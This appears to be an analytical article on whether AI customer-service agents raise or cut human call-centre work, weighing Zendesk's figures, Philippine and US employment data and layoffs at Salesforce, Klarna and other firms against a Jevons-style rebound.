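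Companies decide how much of this latent demand to meet. Eggemeier urges them to treat savings from AI as a "service dividend" and spend them on better service instead of keeping them as profit. According to Swinscoe's *Inside Zendesk's Service Dividend in Action* (2026), Zendesk automated 60 per cent of its own routine enquiries, then moved support staff into engineering and advisory roles, started a community programme for users and rewrote its help pages so that customers could solve more problems alone. The staff who moved stayed employed but changed occupation, and better help pages reduce the number of enquiries.

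Some customers get in touch for things like advice before a purchase or help with a feature they have never tried, while others write because a parcel is late or a bill is wrong. Requests for advice or help could grow enormously if asking became effortless, but complaints cannot grow much beyond the number of things that go wrong. If one in four customers with a late parcel complains today, effortless service would at most roughly quadruple those complaints. Companies would also rather prevent complaints, and Zoom advertises that its AI service agent can contact customers about known problems before they call.

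### How far contacts must grow

Suppose that people handle all N of a company's contacts. The company then brings in AI, contacts multiply by g, and the automated share is a. People now handle

N × g × (1 − a)

contacts, which is more than N only if g is greater than 1/(1 − a). At an automated share of 41 per cent, contacts must grow 1.7 times before people handle more of them than they used to. At 80 per cent they must grow 5 times, and at 95 per cent 20 times. Eggemeier told Tutova that Zendesk's most advanced customers automate 80 to 90 per cent, so their contacts would have to grow five- to tenfold. A company that already automated some contacts needs less growth. If it moves from 20 to 41 per cent, 1.36 times is enough.

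The share a must be measured across all contacts after the growth, because the new ones may be easier for AI to resolve than the old. Suppose a company has 100 contacts and AI takes over 41 of them. If AI also resolves 41 per cent of new contacts, 70 new ones would bring staff back to their old workload. But people who used to think a question wasn't worth the wait will probably ask simple things. If AI resolves 80 per cent of the new contacts, it would take 205 of them to restore the old workload.

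How much contacts grow depends on how customers respond to the time they save. Suppose getting help used to take a customer 20 minutes and now takes four, and 80 per cent of contacts are automated. If contacts have a constant elasticity of 1 with respect to the time needed, they grow fivefold and staff handle as many as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, contacts grow to about 2.2 times their original number, and staff handle 55 per cent fewer.

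Budgets also limit how far human work can grow. Under a new plan, Zendesk charges companies from 99 cents for each customer issue resolved in a conversation. Suppose a company used to spend $500 on 100 contacts, all handled by people at $5 each. If AI now resolves 80 per cent, contacts must rise to 500 to keep staff as busy as before, and the company then pays $500 for its people and $396 for the AI. If it holds the budget at $500, it can afford about 279 contacts, of which people handle 56. So even a company that reinvested every dollar it saved, as Eggemeier recommends, would have 44 per cent less work for its staff. Unless each human-handled contact also becomes cheaper, human work can grow only if companies spend more on service than they did before AI.

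### Zendesk's customers

Zendesk's figures from July 2026 are the most direct evidence that some companies have passed the break-even point. If AI resolves an average of 41 per cent of contacts and the total has doubled, as Mitchell reported, people handle 18 per cent more contacts than before (2 × 0.59 = 1.18). With 3.5 per cent more agents, each would handle about 14 per cent more contacts, close to the 15 per cent gain in the study of suggested replies.

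Mitchell also reports that the median workload of human agents rose by 87 per cent, which does not fit the other figures. Mitchell does not define workload. If it means contacts per agent, then with 3.5 per cent more agents, people would be handling 94 per cent more contacts. Since total contacts only doubled, AI would have resolved about 3 per cent of them, far below 41 per cent. If workload means hours, the figure is just as hard to believe, because McDermott does not think agents are working longer and credits tools that help them answer faster. The workload figure is a median and the others are averages, which may explain part of the gap.

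The 18 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from multiplying two averages, which can mislead. Suppose two firms start with 100 contacts each, and one automates 82 per cent of its contacts while the other automates none, for an average of 41 per cent. If combined contacts double and all the growth is at the firm without automation, people handle 59 per cent more contacts than before. If all the growth is at the automated firm, they handle 23 per cent fewer. Zendesk found that contacts grew faster at companies that automated more, so the true figure is probably below 18 per cent, and the number of contacts handled by people may even have fallen.

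It is also unclear whether AI caused contacts to double. Zendesk chose customers who use its AI, and Mitchell mentions no comparison with companies that do not use it. He also does not give the number of companies or the period over which contacts doubled. If that took three years, contacts grew by 26 per cent a year, which a successful online shop might manage without any change in its service.

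Companies that buy AI agents already differ from other companies before they buy them. Zendesk says that companies using its AI agents solve about 101,000 tickets (recorded enquiries) a year, 22 times as many as its other customers, with teams five times as large. Most of the gap exists because large companies are more likely to buy AI agents. Fast-growing companies also have a reason to buy them, because their staff cannot keep up, but their contacts would have risen anyway.

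Contacts per order or per customer would be a better measure than total contacts. Suppose a shop grows from 100,000 orders and 10,000 contacts to 180,000 orders and 20,000 contacts. Its contacts have doubled, but contacts per hundred orders have risen only from 10 to 11.1. If orders grew for other reasons, easier service explains 2,000 of the 10,000 extra contacts.

*Total Economic Impact* (2025), a Forrester study that Zendesk commissioned, lists a lower contact rate among the benefits of Zendesk's software for high-growth companies. A year later, Zendesk presented more contacts as the benefit. Both can be true if each customer gets in touch less often while the number of customers grows, but then the growth in contacts is not a Jevons effect.

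Another study that Zendesk distributes, by the analyst firm Nucleus Research (March 2026), also suggests that AI saved labour. Companies told the firm that without Zendesk's AI they would need 12 to 15 per cent more staff to keep service at the same level. One mid-sized company handled 22 per cent more contacts, about 17,000 a month, without hiring anyone.

### What happened when companies added earlier channels

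Mitchell recalls that contact volumes jumped about ten years ago, when call centres added live chat, messaging apps and social media. Customers used these channels for things they would previously have let go, and total costs rose, although managers had expected the channels to replace expensive phone calls. Many companies responded by making staff harder to reach. An American index of customer satisfaction fell from 76.9 in 2017 to 73.0 in 2022, though Mitchell allows that other things may have contributed. The index has since recovered.

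Three studies from before generative AI found that a new customer service channel added to staff's work. In *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, Kumar and Telang examined a large American health insurer that let members look up their policies and claims on a website. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that members who used the website made 14 per cent more phone calls. The website showed members details they had never seen before, some of which puzzled them.

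The effect depended on how clear the information was. Calls about information the website explained clearly fell by 29 per cent, while calls about ambiguous information rose substantially. If each kind had made up half the calls, calls about ambiguous information would have had to rise by about 57 per cent to produce the overall result. An AI agent that can explain a confusing claim might prevent many of those calls, so the 29 per cent fall may be the better guide to AI's effect. An agent that gives vague or wrong answers would increase calls.

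Campbell and Frei followed customers of a large American bank for 30 months, comparing people who used online banking with similar customers who had enrolled but never used it. The more active users made about 1.3 fewer transactions a month through other automated channels, and the whole drop was on the automated phone line. Their branch visits and calls to staff rose slightly more than those of the customers who never used online banking, though the difference is hard to see in simple plots of the data. Total transactions rose a great deal.

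Customers might have started banking online because they had more banking to do, especially as the bank encouraged people to enrol when they opened new accounts. But the results were similar among customers whose accounts did not change. Campbell and Frei suggest that people who can check their balance at any time notice more and ask staff about it.

Online banking raised the average cost of serving a customer and reduced short-term profit. Customers who used it were more likely to stay with the bank one, two and three years later, even after Campbell and Frei accounted for the possibility that loyal customers were more likely to choose it. Better retention gives a company a reason to spend more on service, which it must do if human work is to grow.

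The third study, *The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health* by Bavafa, Hitt and Terwiesch, used records from 2008 to 2013 of nearly 100,000 patients of an American health system that was introducing secure messaging between patients and doctors. The messages led to about 6 per cent more office visits. Because their hours were limited, doctors made room by accepting 15 per cent fewer new patients each month. A call centre that receives more contacts but hires nobody will also turn customers away, through longer queues.

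These studies are better evidence for the optimists than Zendesk's figures, because independent researchers measured the contacts that staff handled and compared users with non-users. But where the researchers give a figure, staff work rose by only 6 to 14 per cent, and the older channels could do little of what staff did. A patient's message still needed a doctor to read it, and a bank's website could not settle a dispute. Current AI agents take over the conversation, so they could remove far more of the contacts handled by staff than these channels did, and a similar rise in demand would not make up for the loss.

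### Whether AI is raising contacts now

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 heads of customer service and described AI as reducing contact volume, contrary to Zendesk's account. The two may be counting different things, since managers who report a fall may mean only the contacts that reach staff, which can fall while the total rises.

Some enquiries may never reach the company. In a separate Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, conducted in early 2026 and published in July, people with a service problem were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Someone who asks a general chatbot how to reset a router may have no reason to call the manufacturer, in which case this latent demand creates no work for its staff. But a chatbot that misstates the warranty may prompt a call, as the insurer's website did.

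In the same survey, 87 per cent of customers said that companies using generative AI for service must let them reach a human agent, Gartner reported in August. Zendesk's own survey put the figure at 84 per cent. Customers may want this option without using it, so these figures do not show how many contacts AI will leave to people.

Data from Salesforce, which also sells AI agents for customer service, are more encouraging for staff. The share of contacts that its customers' AI agents passed to people held steady in 2026 as volume grew. If that share stays constant, doubling the number of AI conversations doubles the number of handovers. But people probably used to handle some of the additional conversations from the start, and the handovers from those leave staff with less work than before.

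The largest rise in contacts may come from customers' own AI agents. Eggemeier expects most customer service interactions in 2027 to take place between the customer's AI agent and the company's. Customers would then need almost no effort to get help, and their agents could query every bill and chase every refund. Contacts might grow 20-fold, but the company's AI could settle nearly all of them. If it settled 98 per cent, staff would handle 40 per cent as many contacts as before.

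### Whether the remaining contacts take longer

The break-even rule is based on the number of contacts, but employment depends on hours, which fall by less than contacts if AI handles the easy enquiries first. Let h be the average length of a human-handled contact after automation divided by the average before. Human hours grow if g × (1 − a) × h is more than 1.

For example, suppose that 60 of every 100 contacts are simple and take five minutes, and 40 are complex and take 15. The average is nine minutes. If AI resolves 41 of the simple ones, the remaining 59 contacts average almost 12 minutes, so human hours fall by 23 per cent, although staff handle 41 per cent fewer contacts. The table compares how much contacts would have to grow to restore the original hours, assuming that the mix of enquiries stays the same.

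| Automated share | Growth needed if contacts stay the same length | Growth needed if AI takes the simple ones first |
|---|---|---|
| 41 per cent | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 60 per cent | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 80 per cent | 5 times | 3 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 6 times |
| 95 per cent | 20 times | 12 times |

Whether contacts grow matters most at moderate levels of automation, where a company whose contacts grew by half could need more staff instead of fewer. At high levels, this growth cannot keep human work from shrinking, because the average length of the remaining contacts stops rising once AI handles all the simple ones.

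With Zendesk's reported figures, this example would imply 54 per cent more human hours, but the companies employed only 3.5 per cent more agents. Either the contacts left to humans were not much longer, or AI tools helped agents finish them faster, or contacts grew by less than Mitchell reports. An AI agent can shorten a human contact by collecting the order number and the history of the problem before handing over, or lengthen it if the customer arrives annoyed and has to explain everything again.

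Phone calls also add to the hours, because agents can handle several typed chats at once but only one call. Zendesk, which was promoting a product that answers calls with AI, reported in July 2026 that calls still make up 40 per cent of contact-centre volume and are increasing. If companies automate chat and email faster than the telephone, the average contact left to people will take more of their time.

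The remaining contacts also require more skill. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* argues that companies need fewer entry-level agents but expect more of those who remain, and that demand is growing for people who can handle complex cases, persuade customers to stay or supervise AI. It adds that many contact centres will not reach the automation rates that forecasters project. A company can therefore need as many hours of human service as before but have less use for beginners, who once learned the job by handling simple requests such as password resets.

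## Call-centre employment in the Philippines, the United States and worldwide

The Philippine outsourcing industry employs more people than ever, while customer service employment is falling in the United States and, by one recent count, call-centre employment is falling worldwide. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, sees the Philippine growth as an example of the Jevons paradox. According to *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* (Rogelberg, 2026), he found that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million. He argued that AI has lowered the cost of the work and that companies "are buying more of it, not less".

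### What the Philippine figures count

Slok took his numbers from IBPAP, the trade association of the Philippine outsourcing industry, and they cover much more than call centres. IBPAP's *Industry Overview* (2026) puts the industry's workforce at 1.15 million in 2016 and 1.89 million in 2025, a rise of 64 per cent. Those workers include software developers, animators and game designers.

IBPAP's closest category to call centres, contact centre and business process services, employed 1.68 million people in 2025. It also includes accountants, personnel staff and content moderators. Most of the 200,000 people in healthcare services, such as medical billing, must belong to it too, because the category and the 190,000 technology workers together make up almost the whole industry. Fewer than 1.68 million Filipinos therefore answer customers for a living, but IBPAP gives no separate figure for them.

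| Philippine outsourcing industry | Jobs | Growth in jobs on the previous year | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.15 million | | $22.9 billion | $19,900 |
| 2021 | 1.45 million | 9.8 per cent | $29.5 billion | $20,300 |
| 2022 | 1.57 million | 8.3 per cent | $32.5 billion | $20,700 |
| 2023 | 1.70 million | 8.3 per cent | $35.5 billion | $20,900 |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 7.1 per cent | $38.0 billion | $20,900 |
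| 2025 | 1.89 million | 3.8 per cent | $40.3 billion | $21,300 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 million | 2.6 per cent | $42.3 billion | $21,800 |

The industry added 740,000 jobs in those nine years, 420,000 of them by the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Growth averaged 5.3 per cent a year up to 2022 and 6.4 per cent a year afterwards. But it was faster in 2021 than in any later year, and it has slowed since 2023 while AI tools have improved and spread. If AI were driving the expansion, growth should have held up as the tools got better.

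In August, Slok also argued in *Where Is the AI Jobs Shock* (2026) that mass displacement of office workers would appear first in the Philippines and India, yet unemployment in both countries is well below its 2021 level. National unemployment is too coarse a measure to detect much of this displacement. The Philippine labour force is about 50 million, so if outsourcing firms cut 5 per cent of their staff and none of them found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. The comparison with 2021 is also skewed because the pandemic was still keeping many people out of work that year.

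### Why revenue has grown faster than staff

The Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, the contact centres' trade body, has narrower figures. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that employment in the contact-centre and business-process category grew from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and that the association forecasts 1.73 million for 2026. Revenue rose 6.9 per cent in 2025, nearly twice as fast as employment.

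One reason, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026), is that clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. A firm that charges by the hour loses income when AI shortens the work, but a firm that charges for each problem it resolves can keep the income and employ fewer people.

In July IBPAP cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end is below employment in 2025. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that IBPAP also cut its revenue target from $59 billion to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion. Both ends of the new ranges imply about $23,500 of revenue per worker, roughly 10 per cent more than in 2025. Even at the high end, IBPAP expects revenue to grow by 25 per cent and jobs by 13 per cent from 2025 to 2028.

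IBPAP's president blamed the lower target on AI, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine economist J. C. Punongbayan points out that the old target was very ambitious, requiring jobs to grow 9.6 per cent a year from 2025. The best case now requires about 4 per cent, close to last year's growth. He therefore sees the cut partly as a correction and does not think it proves that AI has reduced employment.

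### Jobs that moved from richer countries

American companies began moving calls offshore in large numbers in the late 1990s, and North American buyers still account for 65 to 70 per cent of the Philippine industry's business. IBPAP estimates that the Philippines had 15 per cent of the world's workforce in outsourced technology and business services in 2022 and 17 per cent in 2025.

Those shares imply that the worldwide workforce grew from about 10.5 million to 11.1 million. If the Philippine share had stayed at 15 per cent, the Philippine industry would have employed about 1.67 million people in 2025, or 100,000 more than in 2022. The other 220,000 new jobs would then have come from the larger share. Because IBPAP rounds the shares to whole percentages, the larger share could explain anything from about a third of the new jobs to all of them. Some of that gain may have come from India or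 other offshore rivals instead of American offices.

Offshoring can also increase the total number of call-centre jobs in the world, but this is not a Jevons effect on jobs. Productivity gains cut the labour needed for each contact, so they add jobs only if the elasticity of demand exceeds 1. Lower wages leave that labour unchanged, so any extra demand adds jobs. If a company moved all its calls to a country where wages were half as high and passed on the saving, it would employ 41 per cent more people even at an elasticity of 0.5.

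Cheap labour also gives companies less reason to automate. Gartner predicts that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than it costs with many offshore agents. A company saves far more per contact by replacing American staff with AI than by replacing Filipino staff, so automation could cut jobs in rich countries first even if the AI worked equally well everywhere.

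Philippine call-centre jobs could fall if American politicians discourage offshoring. Punongbayan cites the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission to return call-centre work to the United States. Clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule took effect, and a fall in jobs there would then be weak evidence about AI's effect.

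### The American decline

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* counted 2,858,710 customer service representatives in the United States. By May 2025 the number had fallen about 9 per cent, to 2.6 million, according to the bureau's *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employers cut 130,180 of these jobs, or 4.8 per cent, between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 per cent.

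These figures cover more than call centres because many representatives work in shops. They would also probably take several years to show a sudden change in staffing in full, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) pools three years of survey responses for each estimate. The May 2025 estimate, for example, includes answers from November 2022.

A separate survey of households also shows a fall. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a table on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, lists 2.16 million full-time customer service representatives in 2023 and 1.93 million in 2025, a fall of 11 per cent. But employment had jumped by almost 300,000 between 2021 and 2023, and in 2025 it was still slightly above its 2018 level, so part of the loss may be a correction after the pandemic.

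American firms that run call centres for other companies are part of the business support services industry, which started shrinking before ChatGPT was released. Employment in the industry was flat in 2021, then fell by 3.0 per cent in 2022, 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 6.7 per cent in 2024, according to FRED's *All Employees, Business Support Services* (2025). FRED data show a further fall of 5.1 per cent in the year to May 2026. Generative AI cannot explain the losses of 2022. Offshoring and older self-service systems can, and they may also explain some of the later losses.

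The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a much slower decline from here. Its *Customer Service Representatives*, updated in August 2026, projects a loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5 per cent, between 2025 and 2035, barely more than employers cut in the year to May 2025. The bureau expects automated systems to gradually take over more tasks, especially in shops, while some companies keep their own service centres for complex enquiries such as refunds and insurance cover. If employment instead kept falling by 4.8 per cent a year, the occupation would lose about 39 per cent of its jobs in a decade.

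### The worldwide count

A worldwide count is needed to show whether call-centre jobs disappeared or moved between countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that global call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The company estimates workforces largely from online career profiles. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, but in no earlier quarter since 2009.

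The decline began in high-income countries, which is consistent with offshoring. Offshoring alone cannot explain it, though, because moving jobs abroad does not reduce the total. Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two grew at similar rates before ChatGPT's release, but afterwards call-centre employment stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing. This comparison resembles difference-in-differences and makes a general economic slump an unlikely explanation. It does not rule out causes specific to customer service, such as better apps and websites.

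The analyst firm Cavell instead expects the number of human agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029, but it estimates that automation will prevent the creation of another 1.9 million jobs. Even this optimistic forecast doesn't support Slok, because it implies that employment would grow faster without automation. By Revelio Labs' count, employment was already falling when Cavell's forecast period began.

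| Count | Latest level | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, whole outsourcing industry (IBPAP) | 1.89 million, 2025 | up 3.8 per cent in a year |
| Philippines, contact centres and business processes (Ayeng) | 1.68 million, 2025 | up 3.7 per cent in a year |
| United States, customer service representatives (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2.6 million, May 2025 | down 4.8 per cent in a year |
| United States, full-time representatives (FRED) | 1.93 million, 2025 | down 11 per cent since 2023 |
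| World, call-centre staff (Revelio Labs) | no total given | down 5.3 per cent since December 2023 |
| World, human agents (Cavell) | 15.3 million, 2025 | forecast up 10 per cent by 2029 |

All the figures except Cavell's forecast are fairly easy to reconcile. If the world had 16 million call-centre staff at the end of 2023, a fall of 5.3 per cent would be about 850,000 jobs. The Philippine industry as a whole added 190,000 jobs between 2023 and 2025, so the rest of the world would have had to lose roughly a million. The United States alone lost about 260,000 customer service representatives in the two years to May 2025.

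It is harder to explain why Philippine employment grew while call centres in middle-income countries generally stalled or shrank. The Philippines may be winning work from its neighbours. Or the growth may have come from accountants, medical billers and other office staff, whom the Philippine figures also count, while the number of people answering customers stayed flat. IBPAP's figures do not show which explanation is right.

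### What a Jevons effect would look like in these figures

A Jevons effect in call centres would mean less human work per customer contact but more human work in total across all the countries that share the market. The table has no data on contacts or prices.

The Philippine figures for 2025 are compatible with a Jevons effect, but also with AI having changed almost nothing. If AI tools let each worker handle 15 per cent more contacts, the gain that suggested replies produced among mostly Philippine agents, then with 3.7 per cent more workers, contacts would have grown by 19 per cent. Revenue rose by only 6.9 per cent, so the price of a contact would have fallen by about 10 per cent, which would fit Slok's account. If AI did not change output per worker, contacts grew by 3.7 per cent and the price rose by about 3 per cent, as might happen if clients were moving more work to the Philippines.

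Executives surveyed by the association ranked extra business from existing clients as the main reason for growth in 2025, followed by new clients and then AI and automation. This does not establish whether AI raised demand by making the work cheaper either, because an existing client may send more work for that reason or because the client has closed an office in the United States.

Revelio Labs' worldwide count is the best test available, and it is evidence against a Jevons effect so far. Demand could still have grown. If each remaining agent handled 15 per cent more contacts, a workforce 5.3 per cent smaller would be handling about 9 per cent more contacts than at the peak. If cheaper service caused all of that growth, the rebound would be about 60 per cent, too little to prevent job losses. Individual companies can still add staff, as the users of Zendesk's AI reportedly did. Worldwide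 employment would grow only if contacts rose faster than output per agent at enough companies to outweigh the job losses elsewhere.

### Beginners, pay and what workers report

The Philippine trade bodies publish headcounts, which do not show how many beginners companies hire. Ayeng describes the extra 60,000 workers in 2025 as new agents hired, but that figure is the net increase and excludes people hired to replace those who left. If a third of the 1.62 million people employed in 2024 left, companies needed 600,000 recruits, 540,000 of them as replacements. Without growth, hiring would then have been only 10 per cent lower.

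Beginners would lose more if employers stopped replacing staff who leave or raised their hiring requirements. The association lists AI and automation skills as the most sought-after in 2025, followed by digital and IT skills. Punongbayan also worries that firms will train too few beginners. He proposes paid apprenticeships and recommends that the government judge training schemes by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more. He has no comparable hiring figures for the Philippines, so he cites American payroll data as a warning.

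In the United States, the payroll records described earlier show customer service jobs shrinking for workers up to age 30. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects 289,500 openings a year, about one for every nine jobs, all to replace people who leave or retire. Most of these jobs require only a high-school diploma and two to four weeks of training, so beginners can still be hired while the occupation shrinks. But if AI lets companies leave vacancies unfilled, beginners will be hurt most.

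The job also matters as a first step into office work. An International Labour Organization working paper cited by Revelio Labs found that in lower-income countries, the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment but a large share of the entry-level office jobs that women and young people rely on. Only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who change jobs go into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product) or software and data, where their median pay rises by 7 to 13 per cent. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

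Pay may be falling behind even where jobs survive. American customer service representatives earned a median of $21.53 an hour in May 2025, 12 per cent less than the median for all workers. Slok and a colleague, Sania Edlich, studied 321 American occupations. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reports that wages in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6.7 per cent behind after 2023, with no significant effect on employment. The gap was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter and absent in the highest. The study covers far more than customer service, but it suggests that job numbers alone are a poor measure of how call-centre workers are faring.

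Philippine unions report job losses that may not show up in industry totals. Employers rarely announce layoffs, according to Ammachchi. The law lets them put workers on "floating status" instead, suspending their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Former employees of the outsourcing firm TTEC complained to the labour department that they lost their jobs when the American telephone company Verizon ended its contract with the firm. TTEC has allegedly put at least 1,500 call-centre workers on floating status. Wipro, an Indian outsourcing firm, did the same to about 400 people in Cebu late last year, citing poor performance.

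The reported reasons in these cases were a lost contract and poor performance, so the cases are not evidence that AI replaced the workers. The numbers are also small compared with a workforce of 1.68 million. But people on floating status remain formally employed, so a company's headcount may not fall until months after their work has stopped. Unions want a law, the Magna Carta for BPO (business process outsourcing) Workers, to end floating status.

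## What employers say: layoffs, reversals and surveys

Philippine outsourcing firms rarely announce layoffs, but several American and European companies have announced theirs and attributed them to AI. Employers can explain which jobs they cut and why, which can't be learned from employment statistics. But executives also have their share prices and products in mind when they explain a cut, and most cuts have more than one cause.

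### Salesforce

Salesforce sells sales and customer service software, including Agentforce, a set of AI agents that answer customers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had used these agents to cut its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 in eight months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. Rogelberg quotes him as saying, "I need less heads."

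It is unclear how many of the 4,000 people lost their jobs. A spokesperson quoted in Oneindia's *Salesforce Layoffs* said that the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and customer success. Unfilled vacancies could explain the whole fall only if 59 per cent of staff were leaving each year. Layoffs do not obviously explain the whole fall either. Thoelcke (2026), in *Salesforce Cuts Costs as Stock Slides. Is the Turnaround Case Real?*, reports restructuring charges of only $4 million in one quarter of that period, enough to pay 200 people $20,000 each in severance. Benioff's figure probably combines layoffs, transfers and unfilled posts.

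The spokesperson also said that the number of support cases had fallen, which could mean all enquiries or only those that reached staff. According to Oneindia's headline, AI does half of the customer division's work. If AI settles half of all contacts and each remaining employee handles as many as before, 5,000 people could handle 11 per cent more contacts than the original 9,000 did. Contacts would have had to double to keep all 9,000 busy. So by the company's own account, there was no Jevons effect on these jobs within eight months.

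Benioff has a commercial interest in this claim, because every job he says Agentforce replaced helps to advertise it. Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, the AI service firm formerly called Intercom (Salesforce, 2026). Zendesk competes for the same customers and publicises the opposite result, that companies which automate more also employ more people. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since each company chooses which to publish. Salesforce also has a reason to hope that its clients don't cut too many staff, because it still charges many of them per user.

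In June 2026 Benioff also said that Salesforce would not hire more software engineers the following year. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that he credited a 30 per cent rise in productivity, after engineers using Claude Code finished in 13 days a migration that was meant to take 231. The migration went about 18 times faster than planned while overall productivity rose by only 30 per cent, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. If the number of engineers stays level and each produces 30 per cent more, software output grows by 30 per cent. The rebound is then 100 per cent, so new work fills all the hours saved but creates no jobs. If Benioff meant that Salesforce would not even replace engineers who leave, the rebound would be smaller.

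According to AlgeriaTech, an official Salesforce filing in August 2026 listed 133 job cuts, mostly in engineering, without mentioning AI, although Benioff was still publicly crediting AI with efficiency gains. In September, *‘We remain true to our mission’* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company planned to hire more people in Britain. In November, employees described another round of layoffs, which Salesforce had not confirmed. Thoelcke notes that the share price had by then fallen 28 per cent since January, and that revenue was growing by only about 6 per cent a year excluding a recent acquisition. Those are ordinary reasons to cut costs. Demand for the company's AI is growing faster than its revenue. *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the latest quarter, against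 4 billion in an earlier period.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said Klarna used to need 3,000 agents and now needed a little over 2,000.

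The chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer chats, yet the need for agents fell by only about 23 per cent. Siemiatkowski later explained that many customers had been asking simple questions, such as whether they had paid. If chats were the agents' only work and their number did not change, the chats left to agents must have taken them, on average, six or seven times as long as those the chatbot took over. The gap would be smaller if agents also answered phone calls.

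All 3,000 agents worked for outsourcing firms rather than for Klarna itself. Siemiatkowski told a podcast in early 2026 that those firms moved the agents to other clients, so nobody lost a job, Customer Experience Dive reports. Even if he is right, the firms could have filled about 700 posts with these agents instead of recruiting. The applicants who would have got those jobs would not appear in any layoff announcement.

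In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that only two freelance agents had started by then and that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. The agents were part of a pilot that offered flexible remote work to students, professionals and Klarna's own customers. According to an earlier Customer Experience Dive article, one aim was to replace the thousands of workers whom Klarna used through outsourcing firms. That would change who employs the agents but might not increase their number.

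IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (November 2026) gave Klarna as an example of an "AI boomerang", in which companies recruit people for work they had expected AI to do. But the workload of Klarna's chatbot has grown since its launch, to the equivalent of 853 full-time staff, according to Computer Weekly. Rehiring after poor results is also not a Jevons effect. It means that AI saved less labour than managers had expected, and doesn't show whether cheaper service brought in more customers.

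Siemiatkowski now describes human service as a "VIP experience" and compares it with handmade furniture, which people came to value more once factories made cheap furniture. Some customers may likewise value a human agent more, but factories still make most furniture, and a premium service for a minority would employ far fewer agents than the service it replaced.

Klarna's workforce has shrunk from more than 7,000 in 2022 to under 3,000. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. He plans no layoffs because about 20 per cent of employees leave each year. At that rate, a company that replaced nobody would fall from 3,000 employees to 1,920 in two years, so his forecast implies that Klarna will start replacing some of those who leave.

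AI cannot explain the whole decline in Klarna's headcount. Klarna laid off about 800 people in 2022, when investors became less willing to fund losses, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that this had nothing to do with AI. Between the last quarter of 2022, where Klarna's own comparison starts, and the end of 2025, headcount fell 49 per cent while revenue rose 104 per cent. Klarna would have needed four times its original revenue to keep its original staff at the new level of revenue per employee. Growth has since slowed, and Klarna (2026) reported revenue up 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, with a net loss of $65 million. A company that is losing money has a reason to employ fewer people, regardless of what its chatbot can do.

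### Block, Snap and Intuit

Narayanan and Kapoor compared what three software companies said about job cuts in 2026 with the companies' circumstances. The three were Block, which owns the payment services Cash App and Square; Snap, which runs Snapchat; and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software.

| Company | Jobs cut | Chief executive's explanation | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
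| Block | 4,000 (February) | AI allows "smaller and flatter teams" | Staff had more than tripled during the pandemic, and the company was under heavy financial pressure |
| Snap | about 1,000 (April) | Mainly AI, which generated 65 per cent of new code | An activist investor had demanded cost cuts, and Snap had lost money every full year since 2017 |
| Intuit | 3,000 (May) | "None of it had to do with AI" | Press reports blamed AI because Intuit announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time |

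Narayanan and Kapoor call such explanations "AI washing", meaning that a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. They report the same mismatch in every story about AI and software layoffs they examined. Their evidence is good for Snap, where 150 of the cuts fell on various roles in the augmented-reality division. If AI had been the cause, Snap would more likely have cut programmers throughout the company. At Block they rely partly on employees, including a data scientist who saw "very limited gains in productivity". She left despite being offered a 75 per cent raise, so she had no financial reason to play down the technology.

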